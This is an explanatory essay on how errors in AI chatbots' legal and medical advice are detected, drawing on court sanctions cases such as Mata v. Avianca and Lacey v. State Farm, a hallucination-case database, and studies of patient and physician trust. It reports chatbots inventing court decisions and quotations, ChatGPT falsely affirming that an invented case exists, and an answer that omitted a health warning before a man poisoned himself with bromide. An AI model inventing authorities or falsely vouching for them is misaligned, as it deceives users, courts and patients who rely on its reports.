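Usually only one person reads a chatbot's wrong answer. If the answer ends up in a court filing, an opponent with a reason to challenge it and a judge who has to rule on it read it too. When either of them finds the error, the judge may describe it in a public decision, so court decisions are an unusually detailed record of plausible errors. But the record contains only errors that somebody in a lawsuit noticed, and most of those are fabrications.

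### How Mata v. Avianca came to light

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel describes what they did next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

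Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practiced for about 30 years, by his own account only in state courts, and did not know this area of federal law. His firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, two large paid databases of court decisions, and the service it used gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting decisions, specific rulings and more cases, wording each request as if such decisions existed, and ChatGPT invented them.

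Schwartz looked up one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He thought it might be unpublished or hard to get, and told nobody. A colleague checked the filing for flow and grammar and signed it without reading any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the decisions, and the few they found did not support Mata's argument. Castel searched too, with the same result, and ordered Mata's lawyers to hand over copies of nine decisions. They filed excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had written.

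The excerpts had docket numbers and the names of real judges, but any lawyer who read them could have seen that something was wrong. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another decision cited itself as a precedent. Schwartz, however, had written the original filing from shorter excerpts and summaries. When he eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it answered that the case "does indeed exist".

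Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He noted that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the error when Avianca first raised it. Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz's firm listed three of the invented cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief, before noticing and correcting the mistake.

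The error came out because Avianca could win the case by discrediting those decisions, anyone with access can look up a published decision by its volume and page number, and the judge had the power to demand copies. A failed search alone was not enough, since Schwartz had the same evidence about *Varghese* as Avianca's lawyers but wanted the decision to exist and found reasons to think it might.

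### What the growing list of cases counts

*Mata* became the most famous such case, but a few earlier ones appear in a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. One is an Australian appeal from May 2023 in which a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, after noticing while teaching how little data there was on the problem.

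The list has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gave 129 cases around May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave 712 at the end of December 2025. The database, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 in May 2026. The legal software company Vaquill recorded 2,184 in October, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the latest figure, 2,334.

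| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Of the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 involved people without a lawyer and 18 involved lawyers. One involved an arbitrator, one a judge, and one both a prosecutor and a judge. The remaining entry did not specify who was involved.

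Experienced professionals also make these mistakes, sometimes without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian story about a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent, which apparently came from an AI response that appeared during an ordinary internet search.

The same 50 entries show which errors courts notice. In 42 of them, the court dealt with at least one thing that did not exist, usually a court decision. Six involved only false quotations or misdescriptions of real decisions, and only one of those six rested on misdescription alone. The other two entries don't include the kind of error. When a court has a reason to read everything in a filing closely, it tends to find both invented and misdescribed cases. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten invented decisions and seven misrepresented ones. Chatbots may invent cases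 more often than they misdescribe real ones, but it seems likely that many filings contain only misdescriptions and never get such a close reading.

An error reaches the database only if somebody puts it in a filing, somebody else notices it, the court discusses it in more than a passing reference, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Errors in lawsuits that settle early, or in filings that a lawyer quietly corrects, are mostly missing. Coverage is also better for countries that publish their court records. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in October, and Charlotin told Robert that his coverage there is strong because the information is easier to get. A few entries may not belong, since he includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, but the true number of cases is probably much higher than the total.

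Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The 2,334 decisions are few beside the 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025, but they cover only the errors that courts noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows what share of filings with such errors that represents. If it is half, 2,334 decisions imply about 4,700 filings. If it is one in twenty, they imply about 47,000.

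### Whether the problem is shrinking

The number of new cases seems to have peaked. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools.

Part of the decline may come from delays in finding decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if the quarterly figures cover the whole database. The database listed only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have found about 230 of the older decisions later, which raised the total for those years by a third. If the figure for the third quarter of 2026 grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 500, above the first quarter's present figure.

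Delay does not explain the whole fall, because the number of cases added per day, regardless of their dates, has also fallen. The fall is more impressive because lawyers now use AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the count has risen. Barrister Matthew Lee's list of suspected and confirmed cases stood at 76 in early September, according to *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), and at 100 eight weeks later, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). With numbers this small, a few weeks of adding older decisions could account for much of the rise.

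Direct tests of the chatbots do not show steady improvement either, at least for the free versions on which people without lawyers often depend. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 got worse again, with 6.57% of its citations hallucinated. At that rate, and if errors occur independently, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one bad one:

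1 − (1 − 0.0657)^10 ≈ 0.49

Errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, so a smaller share of briefs would contain errors, but those briefs would contain more of them. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less familiar, so there was more to check and each check could take longer. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and the models used in the autumn of 2026 may well be better.

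Lawyers may also have become more careful. A lawyer who has read about the sanctions can look up every case in a brief and delete the ones that do not exist. This would keep the brief off Charlotin's list for fabrication, but the brief could still misdescribe the real decisions it cites. The count could then fall more than the number of legal errors does, just as fixing reported errors leaves the unnoticed ones behind.

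### When the judge is nearly persuaded

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a dispute with an insurance company, retired judge Michael Wilner discovered the error because he was curious. The court had appointed him as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case, to decide whether the insurer could keep certain documents secret. The other side, represented by a large team from two law firms, sent him a ten-page brief. One lawyer had used AI tools to write an outline. Lawyers at the other firm copied its research into the brief without knowing its source, and nobody at either firm checked it.

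Wilner's order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) gives an unusual account of a plausible error from the reader's side. He writes that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities in the brief and looked them up to learn more. One was a real decision from 1985, but it did not contain the long, strongly supportive passage that the brief quoted from it. He later found that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist. He had nearly included the false material in a court order.

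Wilner had at first found only two of the problems. When he emailed the lawyers about them, they removed those two citations, thanked him and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. He discovered the others only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves. He rejected the briefs, refused to order the disclosures their client wanted, and made the firms pay $31,100.

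He also remarks that the false citations were close to correct about the law. This helps explain why an experienced judge found them convincing, though it does not excuse their use. A reader who knows the law has less reason to doubt a false citation for a roughly correct proposition than one for a strange proposition.

When lawyers correct a brief, they may fix only the errors someone has pointed out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware ruling of November 2026 about a lawyer whose brief contained invented quotations from real decisions. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the decisions in place. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

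### When the opponent notices nothing

Avianca's lawyers checked the citations used against them, but some lawyers do not. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California employment case, the losing side's lawyer drafted his appeal briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and used other AI programs to check the results for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reports that 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions in his opening brief were invented.

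The California Court of Appeal (2025) found chatbot errors in a lawyer's briefs. The opposing lawyers seem to have learned of the errors only when the court issued an order about them. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not alerted it.

The opinion does not explain how opposing counsel missed so many false quotations. One possible reason is that the appeal was weak. The court found its arguments wholly without merit, and a lawyer who can win on other grounds has little reason to spend a client's money looking up the other side's cases. Opposing lawyers have much more reason to check citations when a false one might decide the case.

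A case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania comes close to measuring how many citation errors opposing lawyers catch. The judge found eight places in a motion filed in November 2025 where the lawyers had misquoted a decision, cited it for something it did not say, or relied on the wrong jurisdiction. He began drafting an order about possible sanctions but held it back to see whether the opposing side would also use false citations. The opposing side used none and flagged one false quotation in the motion.

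If that quotation was among the judge's eight, the opposing lawyers reported 12.5% of the errors he found. One case cannot establish a general rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 53%. The lawyers may also have noticed other errors and thought them not worth mentioning. But they were paid professionals reading a document written to defeat their client, so they should catch more errors than a member of the public would.

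Some judges now expect lawyers to check the citations in their opponents' filings. An ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026) reports that over the previous year courts had admonished lawyers for missing fake citations, and that judges in at least two cases had refused them fees or other relief. These penalties give lawyers a reason to check even when they expect to win, but they don't help in disputes where neither side has a lawyer.

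### When the court itself relies on an invented case

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, nobody caught the fictitious cases before the trial court ruled. A wife asked the court to reopen the divorce, arguing that her husband had improperly notified her of it only by publishing a notice. The court refused. The appeal ruling, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), found that the refusal relied on court decisions that did not exist, cancelled it and ordered a new hearing. The two fictitious cases had apparently come from the husband's side, according to Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam*. Of the 15 citations in his lawyer's briefs, 11 were invented, and the appeal court imposed a $2,500 penalty.

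The wife could have lost her case for good because of court decisions that did not exist. An appeals court corrected the result, but appeals take time and money, and many people who lose in a trial court never appeal.

Charlotin's entries from the spring of 2026 include another Georgia order, which the state's supreme court cancelled because of invented and misrepresented decisions, and a Québec arbitration award, which a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on non-existent authorities. India's Supreme Court was examining a claim that a Mumbai tribunal had cited several Supreme Court judgments that nobody could trace.

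Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, including false quotations. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web.

Most of these errors came to light because the losing party had a reason to read the ruling closely. If the losing party doesn't challenge it, the ruling stands, and it may make the invented case harder to recognize as fake because anyone who searches for the case will find a genuine court document that treats it as real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases have chosen to represent such cases.

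### Five kinds of citation error

American lawyers cite a decision by its name and by the volume and page where it appears in a published series. Liu and colleagues, writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, sort false citations found in real court filings into five kinds. Searching for the name and page reference exposes only the first two kinds in the table. Detecting the other three requires checking the text of the decision. The examples come from *Mata* and *Lacey*, except for the wrong page number, which is made up for illustration.

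| Kind of error | Example | Does searching for the citation expose it? | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | *Shaboon v. Egyptair*, which no court decided | Yes | A complete database |
| Name and reference do not match | *Miller v. United Airlines*, with a reference that belongs to *Greenleaf v. Garlock* | Yes | A complete database |
| Wrong page | A passage on page 489 cited to page 498 | No | The text with its official page numbers |
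| Misquotation | The passage that was not in the 1985 decision in *Lacey* | No | The text |
| Misrepresented decision | *In re Rimstat*, about lawyers' misconduct, cited on how bankruptcy pauses lawsuits | No | The text, and enough law to understand it |

Even a simple search is less conclusive than the table suggests, because free databases do not contain every decision. If a search finds nothing, the case may be invented or it may be behind a paywall, which is what Schwartz assumed. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free non-profit database covers every jurisdiction and courts can reasonably expect people without lawyers to check that a case exists. They found that free American databases often lack official page numbers, so page references are hard to check without a subscription.

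The errors also differ in how much harm they do. A wrong page number mostly wastes time, and some misquotations do just as little harm. For example, a real brief written before ChatGPT quoted a court as having jurisdiction "over" all civil proceedings, where the decision has "of". Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten such slips in old briefs, which suggests that small errors went unnoticed long before chatbots. Misrepresenting a decision is more dangerous because it can change the outcome of a case. Software can now do some of the checking, but a person who cannot follow the decision also cannot tell whether the software is right.

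None of the five kinds covers an omission, such as a later ruling that overturned the decision the chatbot cites. Every citation in such an answer could be real and correctly quoted and described, and someone who relied on the advice could still lose the case. Hicks also counts arguments that "quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes.

### Tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers sell AI research tools that search a database of real decisions before writing an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search should greatly reduce the number of invented cases, but it does less to prevent misstatements, because it may return an irrelevant decision or the model may misread a relevant one.

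*Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues (2025), the best-known test of AI legal research tools, found that they hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that did not support it. A lawyer who looked up the source in the second kind of answer would find a real decision.

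These percentages are shares of answers, so they cannot be compared directly with Liu and colleagues' 6.57%, which is a share of citations. An answer with several citations has several chances to go wrong. The researchers also deliberately included difficult questions. They tested the tools in 2024, so current versions may do better.

More recent evidence comes from court decisions, which give no error rate. Within two days in April 2026, Charlotin's list gained three cases involving professional legal tools. One involved a LexisNexis product and seven invented decisions, another involved a different LexisNexis product and three invented decisions, and the third involved CoCounsel, a legal AI assistant. These entries show that lawyers using professional tools still file invented cases, but they are weaker evidence that the tools invented those cases. A lawyer facing sanctions may prefer to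 blame an expensive legal product, or may have used more than one program.

Lawyers can also misunderstand what a tool does, and those who believe it has already checked its citations may see no reason to check them again. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for State Farm, the insurer in *Lacey*, who believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Neither was true, and non-existent authorities appeared in eight filings.

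### Advice that no court sees

Most people who ask a chatbot about the law are not writing a court filing. A tenant moving out after six years might ask whether her landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting, and the chatbot might say yes. In many places this is wrong, because landlords cannot charge for ordinary wear. If she believes the answer, she gives up the money and does not sue, so no judge sees the error. The landlord may know better, but he has no reason to tell her. The answer may also cite no cases that she could look up.

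If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and told her that the landlord owed her three times the deposit, she might have sued. The landlord would have contested the claim, and the judge would have asked for its legal basis. Courts are therefore more likely to expose advice that overstates someone's rights than advice that understates them. Even if understatements are common, almost none appear in a collection of court decisions.

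Contracts escape checking for a different reason. Two friends who open a café may ask a chatbot to draft their partnership agreement. If the draft doesn't say what happens when one partner leaves, neither has a motive to look for faults in it, because both want the agreement to work when they sign it. The omission matters only if they fall out, perhaps years later. Even then they may settle privately, or a judge may rule on the agreement without learning that a chatbot wrote it.

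A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how few wrong legal answers would reach a public list. Suppose 10,000 people receive a wrong legal answer and 200 of them repeat it in a court filing. If the opponent or the judge notices half of those errors, and the judge discusses a fifth of those in a public decision, the result is 20 public decisions. If the errors are misdescriptions of real cases and they notice only a tenth, the result is four.

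The judges in *Noland* caught the false quotations in front of them, but they warned of others that "are circulated, believed, and become 'fact' and 'law' in some minds".

The tenant's only remaining protection is her own judgement. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) tested how lay people respond to legal advice in three experiments with a total of 288 participants. People who did not know where the advice came from were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's. Those who knew the source were about equally willing to act on either. In the third experiment, participants had to say which advice came from a chatbot. They scored 0.59, somewhat better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

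People who preferred the chatbot's advice were not necessarily wrong, since some of it may have been as good as the lawyers'. The experiments compared advice from the two sources without planting errors, so they cannot measure how often people accept wrong advice. Recognizing a chatbot's style is also a different skill from recognizing bad law. A tenant who knows she is talking to ChatGPT still has to judge whether its answer about her deposit is right.

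To measure how often tenants accept wrong answers, researchers would need housing lawyers to identify those answers using each tenant's full situation and local law. Without those details, the lawyers could also fail to flag an answer that is correct in general but omits the deadline for getting the deposit back.

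## Medical errors: how clinicians and patient studies expose them

An opponent in a lawsuit has a reason to look for false citations, but nobody is paid to argue against the medical advice a patient gets. Patients usually judge the advice by whether they get better, which is a poor test because colds, sore backs and many rashes clear up with or without treatment. Suppose 92 of 100 people with a cold recover within ten days on good advice, and 90 of 100 on useless advice. Recovery then multiplies the odds that the advice was good by 92/90, so a patient who thought it had a 50% chance of being good should now think it has about a 50.5% chance. Most people who feel better will raise their confidence in the chatbot by more than that.

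Harm can also come too late for the patient to connect it with the advice. Someone who stops taking blood pressure tablets because a chatbot said he could may feel fine for years and then have a stroke. Harm from an omitted warning is even harder to trace. If a chatbot recommends ibuprofen for a sore back and doesn't mention blood thinners, most readers are unaffected because they don't take any. A reader who does take them and starts to bleed may not suspect the ibuprofen, and she won't find a false statement if she rereads the conversation.

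### The man who replaced table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal.

His blood tests were abnormal. The laboratory reported a normal sodium level but a chloride level of 126, above the normal range of 98 to 108. Doctors routinely calculate an "anion gap", which is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate. It is normally positive, but his was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. One possible explanation is a false chloride reading, because the common laboratory test for chloride also responds to high levels of bromide, a related substance. After consulting Poison Control and a medical reference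 work, the doctors concluded that bromide poisoning was the most likely cause.

Within a day of admission, the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. As he improved, he was able to explain what had happened. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide could replace chloride, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range. He spent three weeks in the hospital and was still well two weeks after discharge.

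He had noticed acne, fatigue, insomnia, unsteadiness and thirst, but he blamed his neighbor rather than his diet. The doctors identified the poison from his blood before they knew about the chatbot.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know exactly what he asked or what it answered. Based on the dates, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, it listed bromide and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. If the man received a similar answer, the error was an omission. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but the answer did not say that people shouldn't eat it. He may also have asked about chemistry without mentioning food, or ignored a warning.

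According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, which say that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But the man thought he was healthy and was asking about salt, so he might not have thought this applied to him even if he had read it.

Published cases, like court decisions, overrepresent errors that leave evidence. Bromide poisoning distorts a routine blood test and was rare enough to be worth writing up. If a man followed a chatbot's advice to wait another month before showing a doctor his mole, he would be diagnosed later, but no laboratory test would reveal the delay. To find errors like that, researchers have to show people answers that the researchers already know to be good or bad.

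### Whether lay people can tell good medical answers from bad

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) tested GPT-3, an early language model, on 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". By their combined ratings, 56% of the answers were of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy.

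The researchers picked 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 answers by doctors, and showed each participant ten of the 90 at random. In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people judged the answers without being told the source.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
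| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants accepted 95% of the good AI answers and 87% of the poor ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.5). One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which sounds like something a careful doctor would say.

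The 87% is not quite a false acceptance rate, because an answer that all four physicians rated "maybe" counted as low accuracy even though none of them had called it wrong. The comparison with doctors is also weaker evidence for the AI than it seems. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that the doctors were volunteering on a forum and probably not giving their best answers. Some of their replies are hurried and full of typing errors. Participants were also imagining somebody else's illness, so they had less reason to be careful than a patient would and lacked a patient's knowledge of her own body.

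A later study found much better judgement. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five contained inaccurate advice. The share of participants who agreed that this advice was accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for headache. On average, people accepted 23% of the inaccurate answers and 75% of the accurate ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4.

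How the errors arose probably explains much of the difference. GPT-3 made its mistakes while trying to answer, whereas Denecke and Gabarron told an AI to write inaccurate advice, and planted errors are often easier to notice than real ones. Their participants also saw three conversations about each problem, one of them inaccurate, so they could compare them. The 23% is therefore more likely too low than too high for the errors people meet in real conversations. The researchers labelled the advice as accurate or inaccurate themselves, and no clinician checked it.

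In Denecke and Gabarron's study, people who felt confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot's advice significantly more or less than others. Disclaimers such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Tone made little difference, although Steyvers and colleagues had found that unsure wording lowered people's confidence considerably. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so their study could easily have missed an effect of tone.

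People do seem to use common sense to judge health advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 American adults rate advice that was either intuitive or accurate but surprising. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care at once, and the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found the intuitive advice more credible, and the gap was wider for chest discomfort than for a question about eggs and cholesterol. The gap was at least comparable to the effect of attributing the advice to a nurse rather than an AI. Landrum and colleagues did not test false advice, but a reader who relies on intuition will tend to accept an error that fits it, such as advice to soak beans overnight and cook them slowly all day.

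### What the user says and what the user takes away

People in these experiments read finished answers, but a real patient first has to describe the problem and later decide what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what goes wrong at each step.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two scenarios each. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

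| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 95% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

The chatbots could identify the right conditions, but their success rate fell by more than a quarter when a person had to describe the symptoms, and about half of the remaining successes were lost before the person's final answer. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that nearly half of the control group named one.

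Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

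Given the full scenario, the chatbots chose the right course of action only 56% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. People in all groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

A tester who grades only the chatbot's answers will miss many of the failures. The tester can grade each answer twice, once against what the user typed and once against the full facts of the case. If "lie down in a dark room" is reasonable for the headache the user described but dangerous for the one she has, her description left out something important. A good doctor would have asked about it, so the chatbot is still partly at fault. The tester also has to record what the user did next, because a correct answer that the user misreads can do as much harm as a wrong one.

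Users can also introduce false information themselves. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a study in The Lancet Digital Health that ran more than a million prompts through nine language models. The models could repeat false medical claims when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes or in health discussions from social media. A patient who pastes in a mistaken note may take the chatbot's repetition of the mistake as independent confirmation.

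The models in Bean and colleagues' trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Simulated patients would make testing newer models quicker, but they gave misleading results when the researchers tried them. Patients played by GPT-4o named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results in a given scenario did not predict people's results. Newer assessments mostly do not involve users. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes two, in BMJ Open and JAMA Network Open, in which researchers put open-ended and closed questions to chatbots. Such tests can show that an answer is wrong, but not whether a real user would have asked the same question or followed the answer.

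Many users still find chatbots helpful. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China and surveyed another 546. Interviewees said that AI helped them judge how serious a symptom was, prepare for appointments and understand their doctors. A patient who brings a chatbot's opinion to an appointment also gives a clinician a chance to correct it. But the survey included only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so it excluded anyone whom a chatbot had wrongly persuaded to stay at home all that time.

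### Whether physicians catch the errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors recognize when a chatbot's advice is wrong. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing which group they came from.

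Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If they did no harm in the other three, the average loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

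Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were categories for images rather than persuasive paragraphs, but the very experienced readers still followed many of the wrong ones, even though they were competent to judge most of these mammograms.

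*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were unaided. Whether AI helps a doctor overall therefore depends on both how often it is wrong and how often the doctor notices.

Clinicians and AI work well together in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial of AMIE, an experimental medical AI system. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified these errors, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The cardiologists could compare the responses with the patient's test results, which a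 patient at home cannot do. The 6.5% also includes only the errors that cardiologists reported, not any they overlooked.

### How clinicians grade answers

All these studies depend on clinicians to judge which answers are right. Clinicians first write down what they will grade, such as factual accuracy, completeness and possible harm, and what each score means. Several of them then grade the same answers separately, ideally without knowing who or what wrote them. Finally, they compare their scores and settle the differences.

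Evaluations often fall short of this. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded medical answers from language models. Twenty-two of the studies used no more than two graders, and most panels came from a single specialty. Five studies did not define their criteria, and others used the same word for different things, so that "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity. Twelve studies rated whether an answer could cause harm, and only one checked whether it gave appropriate warnings. Most of these assessments could have given the answer in the bromide case a good score for accuracy despite its omission.

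Many studies rate answers on a five-point scale and report the average, which can hide a dangerous answer. If 99 answers score 5 and one scores 1, the average is 4.96. Studies therefore need separate scores for how likely an answer is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Recommending ibuprofen without the warning about blood thinners would score low on likelihood and high on severity.

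Physicians can also grade answers differently when they know which ones came from an AI. Shekar and colleagues had three of their original physicians grade both the doctors' and the AI's answers, knowing the source of each, and they rated the AI's significantly lower than the doctors'. Six other physicians graded the same answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, some of the contrast may come from differences between the graders. But the study's labels of high and low accuracy came from the physicians who knew they were grading an AI. If that made them too harsh, some of the "low accuracy" answers that lay people accepted were fine.

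Graders also disagree, and a simple percentage understates by how much. Suppose two doctors each mark 10 of 100 answers as unsafe, and only five of the answers are the same. They agree on 90 answers, but they would agree on about 82 if each had picked ten at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, the two doctors' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of the 15 answers that at least one doctor marked, both marked only five.

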